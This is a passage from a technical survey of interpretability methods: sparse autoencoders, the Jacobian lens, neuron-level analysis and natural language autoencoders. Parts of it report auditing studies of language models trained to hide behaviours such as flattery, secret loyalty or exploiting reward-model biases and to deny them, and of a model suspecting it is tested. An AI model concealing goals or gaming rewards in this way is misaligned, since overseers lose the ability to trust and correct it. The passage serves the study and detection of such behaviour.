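They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and 0.5 for random guessing. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, 0.381 when also given the downstream connections, and 0.355 when the favoured output tokens were added. Ten groups is a small sample, but the texts that people normally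 use to label latents were hardly better than guessing for identifying which one affects the answer.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. The team had reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with difficult problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something that other methods cannot do. It tried to find such a use in the harmful-intent study.

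That result alone would not have changed their plans. They were more concerned that other groups had found SAEs worse than simple methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and that SAEs had few clear successes. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they didn't abandon them, and Google released a new collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models later that year.

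Smith and colleagues were also unsure how much their own test could show. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail with a small k. The reader who objected to the use of one layer similarly argued that an ideal SAE, with no error and one latent for every feature of the model, might still lose to ordinary probes, even though it would be extremely valuable for tracing how the model computes its answers. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this possibility. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using current SAEs as detectors than against the existence of the features they are meant to capture.

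### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results share a cause. In probing, steering and unlearning, the user names a concept in advance, and there are many good ways to act on a named concept. SAEs should do better when the user wants to find out which concepts matter, even if the concepts themselves are familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it makes people click on headlines.

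Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

One can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by labelling headlines for the concept directly, so the method tolerates faulty latents. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can still lead to the right hypothesis, though it would be useless as a detector.

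The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or running the same procedure without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the best evidence for the argument because it compares the method with real competitors, though Movva and Peng also worked on the method. It provides little evidence about whether SAEs find a model's own features, since a latent only has to suggest something true about headlines.

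In another example, Anthropic researchers used a related kind of dictionary to study how Claude writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not mention a comparison with another method in this case.

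The distinction between known and unknown concepts was proposed after most of the results it explains, so its ability to explain them is weak evidence for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues also allow for exceptions, such as the improved steering results. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has reached a similar view. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but said that simple methods work better when the concept is already known.

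### Tests of the discovery argument

Finding faults in a dataset is a small-scale test of discovery, because nobody knows the faults in advance. Using a latent for question marks, Smith and colleagues noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions. They doubt they would have found this with linear probes alone. Removing such clues also improved their linear probe, so their comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

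Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes with SAEs but then matched them without one. On a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels, and the predictions were often right. A vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers also found mislabelled sentences by checking where logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the labels.

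Kantamneni and Engels also found the full-stop clue without an SAE, by running the ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking where it responded most strongly. They still consider SAEs more convenient here because descriptions of the latents already exist, and they think the ordinary method could miss a clue that was only the second or third most important.

In the largest test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each model not to admit to the behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one additional tool, and made ten guesses about what the behavior was.

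With chat alone, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts and collected the responses, which raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Some tools that use the model's activations helped on the easier models. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

This does test discovery, and the SAE did badly, but the result is for one particular tool, which showed the investigator the most active latents on 50 general prompts. Those prompts might not trigger a behavior that appears only in special situations. The SAE was an existing one from the company Goodfire, and if it was trained before the researchers added the hidden behaviors, it may have had no latents for them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that revealed useful evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator, because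 the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a correct guess.

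## Sparse readings built on words, neurons or sentences

Many of the problems described so far come from having to learn the dictionary. Training can mix features together, let one latent absorb another, or produce different directions from a different random initialization. In 2026, several groups tried to describe activations using the words in the model's vocabulary, the model's own neurons, or a few paragraphs of English instead of a learned dictionary.

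### The Jacobian lens

A language model already has one labelled direction for every token it can produce. These directions are the rows of the *unembedding matrix*, which the model multiplies by the final activation to score each token. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. It works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly further back, because later layers change how the model represents information.

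The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for those changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute the directions for a layer as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and work out how a small change to the activation at that layer would change the final activation, both at the same token and at every later one. The result is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian.
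2. Average these matrices over all positions in 1,000 prompts.
3. Multiply the unembedding matrix by the average. Each row of the product is the direction for one token.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the unembedding row for "fish" is (1, 0). If the first row of the Jacobian is (0.9, 0.3) on one prompt and (0.1, 0.5) on another, the J-lens direction for "fish" is their average, (0.5, 0.4). The logit lens would use (1, 0).

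The average is meant to capture what an activation makes the model ready to say in general, rather than what it causes in one particular context. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The top-scoring words changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote none of them.

### A code made of words

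To list the words active in an activation h, Gurnee and colleagues approximate it as

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where each v is the direction for one token. They choose the tokens by gradient pursuit, a cheaper relative of orthogonal matching pursuit. It also adds one direction at a time, but then improves the coefficients with a gradient step instead of solving for them exactly. Simply taking the k highest-scoring words would give a more repetitive list, because similar words have similar directions.

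The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so without a limit, words could reconstruct far more of the activation even if they were unrelated to it. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 words. They acknowledge that this limit is somewhat arbitrary, but they estimate it by adding words until the next one improves the reconstruction by less than a direction from an equally large random set would. They compare against a random set because, in a set that large, some direction will always fit a little by chance. The median number of words was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in most of the rest.

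These words explain very little of the activation. At the median number of words, they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, which would be a failing score for an SAE.

Yet this small part has a large effect on the model's output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced that sport with another in the model's activations. They did this with the J-lens directions and with ordinary concept vectors, made by averaging activations. They split each concept vector into a part they could rebuild from 16 words and a remainder, and scaled all the changes to the same size.

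| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | – | 88% |
| Part rebuilt from words | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

This result follows partly from the method, which picks directions for their effect on output words. Tests of reasoning are more informative. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions across many layers brought accuracy on two-step reasoning questions close to zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. An SAE could fail to reconstruct a component this small and still have a low FVU.

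#### How the limit differs from an SAE's L0

An SAE learns its dictionary under a sparsity limit, so a badly chosen K can distort the directions themselves. Limiting a J-lens reading to 25 words has less effect than setting K = 25 in an SAE, because the J-lens directions are fixed before anyone chooses k. A bad k makes the list of words too short or pads it with words that fit by accident, but it doesn't change the direction for a word such as "fish".

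Neither number is a count of concepts, because related words tend to be active together. After the model read only the word "shark", the words "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" were also active. When it read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them became active within the first few items, including words it had not yet reached. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were active at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. So 25 active words may well represent only a handful of ideas, with several words for each.

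A fixed dictionary can't name a concept that has no entry in it. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues also found some lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether the early layers really contain no interpretable words or whether the lens fails there.

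An SAE can represent some of what is missing. Only a small fraction of SAE latents had directions close to the J-lens words, and the rest mostly tracked syntax and other bookkeeping. In some layers, the latents closest to the words affected the next layer more strongly than the J-lens directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these latents may be closer to the directions the model uses, since a latent doesn't have to correspond to a single token.

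### The case for neurons

Between its attention steps, a transformer has MLP layers, and their hidden units are its neurons. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact and requires no training. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable. In Bricken and colleagues' ratings, the median score for neurons was 0 out of 14.

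Several groups now think the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model produce an answer. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that superposition had been a misdiagnosis.

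Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find the best-known example of superposition, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. He blames flaws in the model's architecture for making its last layer hard to interpret. With a newer design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they pack unrelated concepts together.

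He attributes most of the remaining cases to how the neurons developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think its triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". His preliminary estimates are that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

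#### What the measurements show

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present Goodfire's technical evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

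They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, and SAEs with random parts do almost as well as trained ones on similar tests. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

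Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in one about the author of a Gospel, for the evangelist. Judged only by the prompts in which it fires, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

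Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a meaningful test because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would tend to add something of both whenever it fired. But they read the vectors with the J-lens, which could miss a second meaning that has no single-word name. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

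#### Objections

The Goodfire sparsity figure comes from one model and leaves out an "expert" that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. For each, they measured how many neurons the model must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
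| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma, against 37.9% in the smallest), but a larger number. The largest Gemma needs an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while SAEs for the same family typically use between 10 and 150 latents. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because this test removes neurons from every layer at once, whereas SAEs are usually tested by splicing one into a single layer. Still, a code with thousands of entries per layer is hard to call short. This doesn't conflict with Arora and colleagues' result, since tracing one answer requires only the neurons that matter for that answer.

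Part of the neatness may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting the tokens into groups with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. They have not yet tried this on the model Goodfire used.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts researchers use. A major purpose of interpretability is to explain behavior that nobody expected, and a neuron that is simple on ordinary text might not be simple there. There is contrary evidence from an older image model, too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet gave less complete and less readable explanations than principal components did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an outdated architecture,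 but this would need testing.

Some of the dispute is about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet some of these and not others. The "John" neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs but arguably plays a single causal role, so the 0 out of 14 from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 don't measure quite the same thing.

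#### What this means for SAEs

The argument for training SAEs on MLP neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did, is now considerably weaker. A model has only one set of neurons, so using them directly avoids a dictionary that changes from one training run to the next.

But most SAEs are trained on the residual stream, where the case for superposition is stronger. The largest Gemma has about 1.3 million neurons, and all of them write to a stream of a few thousand numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression is needed much more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, both sides describe the same model correctly and disagree mainly because they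 look at different parts of it.

In practical tests, neurons have some of the same weaknesses as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained with labels. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, which is better than steering with SAE latents has worked in most comparisons.

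### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the sparse code with ordinary text, so it isn't limited to a vocabulary of single words or neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the original activation from that description alone.

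The loss is the same squared error as for an SAE:

‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor can learn directly from this error, but the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. It generates several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and later penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

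That is close to the range of many SAEs, but the code is much longer. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, so 500 tokens can carry up to 8,500. The GPT-2 SAE in the earlier example used about 1,400. (Predictable English carries far less than the maximum, and the activations come from much larger models.)

#### How the researchers tested the descriptions

The two models might develop a code that carries information in the wording of the descriptions rather than their meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of such a code.

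They also edited descriptions to see if the model's behavior would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the "grab it" couplet, the description also showed a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words too, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

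In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the conversation indicated this, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In the most demanding test, AI investigators audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. An SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

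This comparison favours the NLA because its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the model's biases, whereas the SAE had trained only on general text. This information helps an auditor, but a true statement in a description may have come from those weights rather than from the activation.

#### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

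NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the general theme of a text accounts for 70% of the variance in an activation, and the name of a particular king for 2%, along a perpendicular direction. If the reconstructor takes each description at face value, the explained variance is:

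- 72% with the theme and the right king
- 70% with the theme alone
- 68% with the theme and a wrong king, whose direction is also perpendicular

All three would count as good reconstructions. The reconstructor may also learn that names are often wrong and give them little weight, in which case the verbalizer receives almost no penalty for inventing one.

In the experiments, claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be useful for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and distrusting specifics.

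These checks compare claims about the text with the original, so they don't work for the more interesting claims about what the model is "thinking". For one such claim, that the model suspects it is being tested, the researchers made their test prompts more realistic and checked whether the descriptions mentioned tests less often. They generally did. In several evaluations, the descriptions also mentioned tests even though the model itself never did. These results support the overall trend, but they don't show that any single description is correct.

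SAE labels can be wrong too, but a latent's label stays the same across texts, so researchers can test it on thousands of examples and correct it once. An NLA writes a new description each time. It also generates around 500 tokens for each input token, which makes it too slow to run on more than parts of a long conversation.
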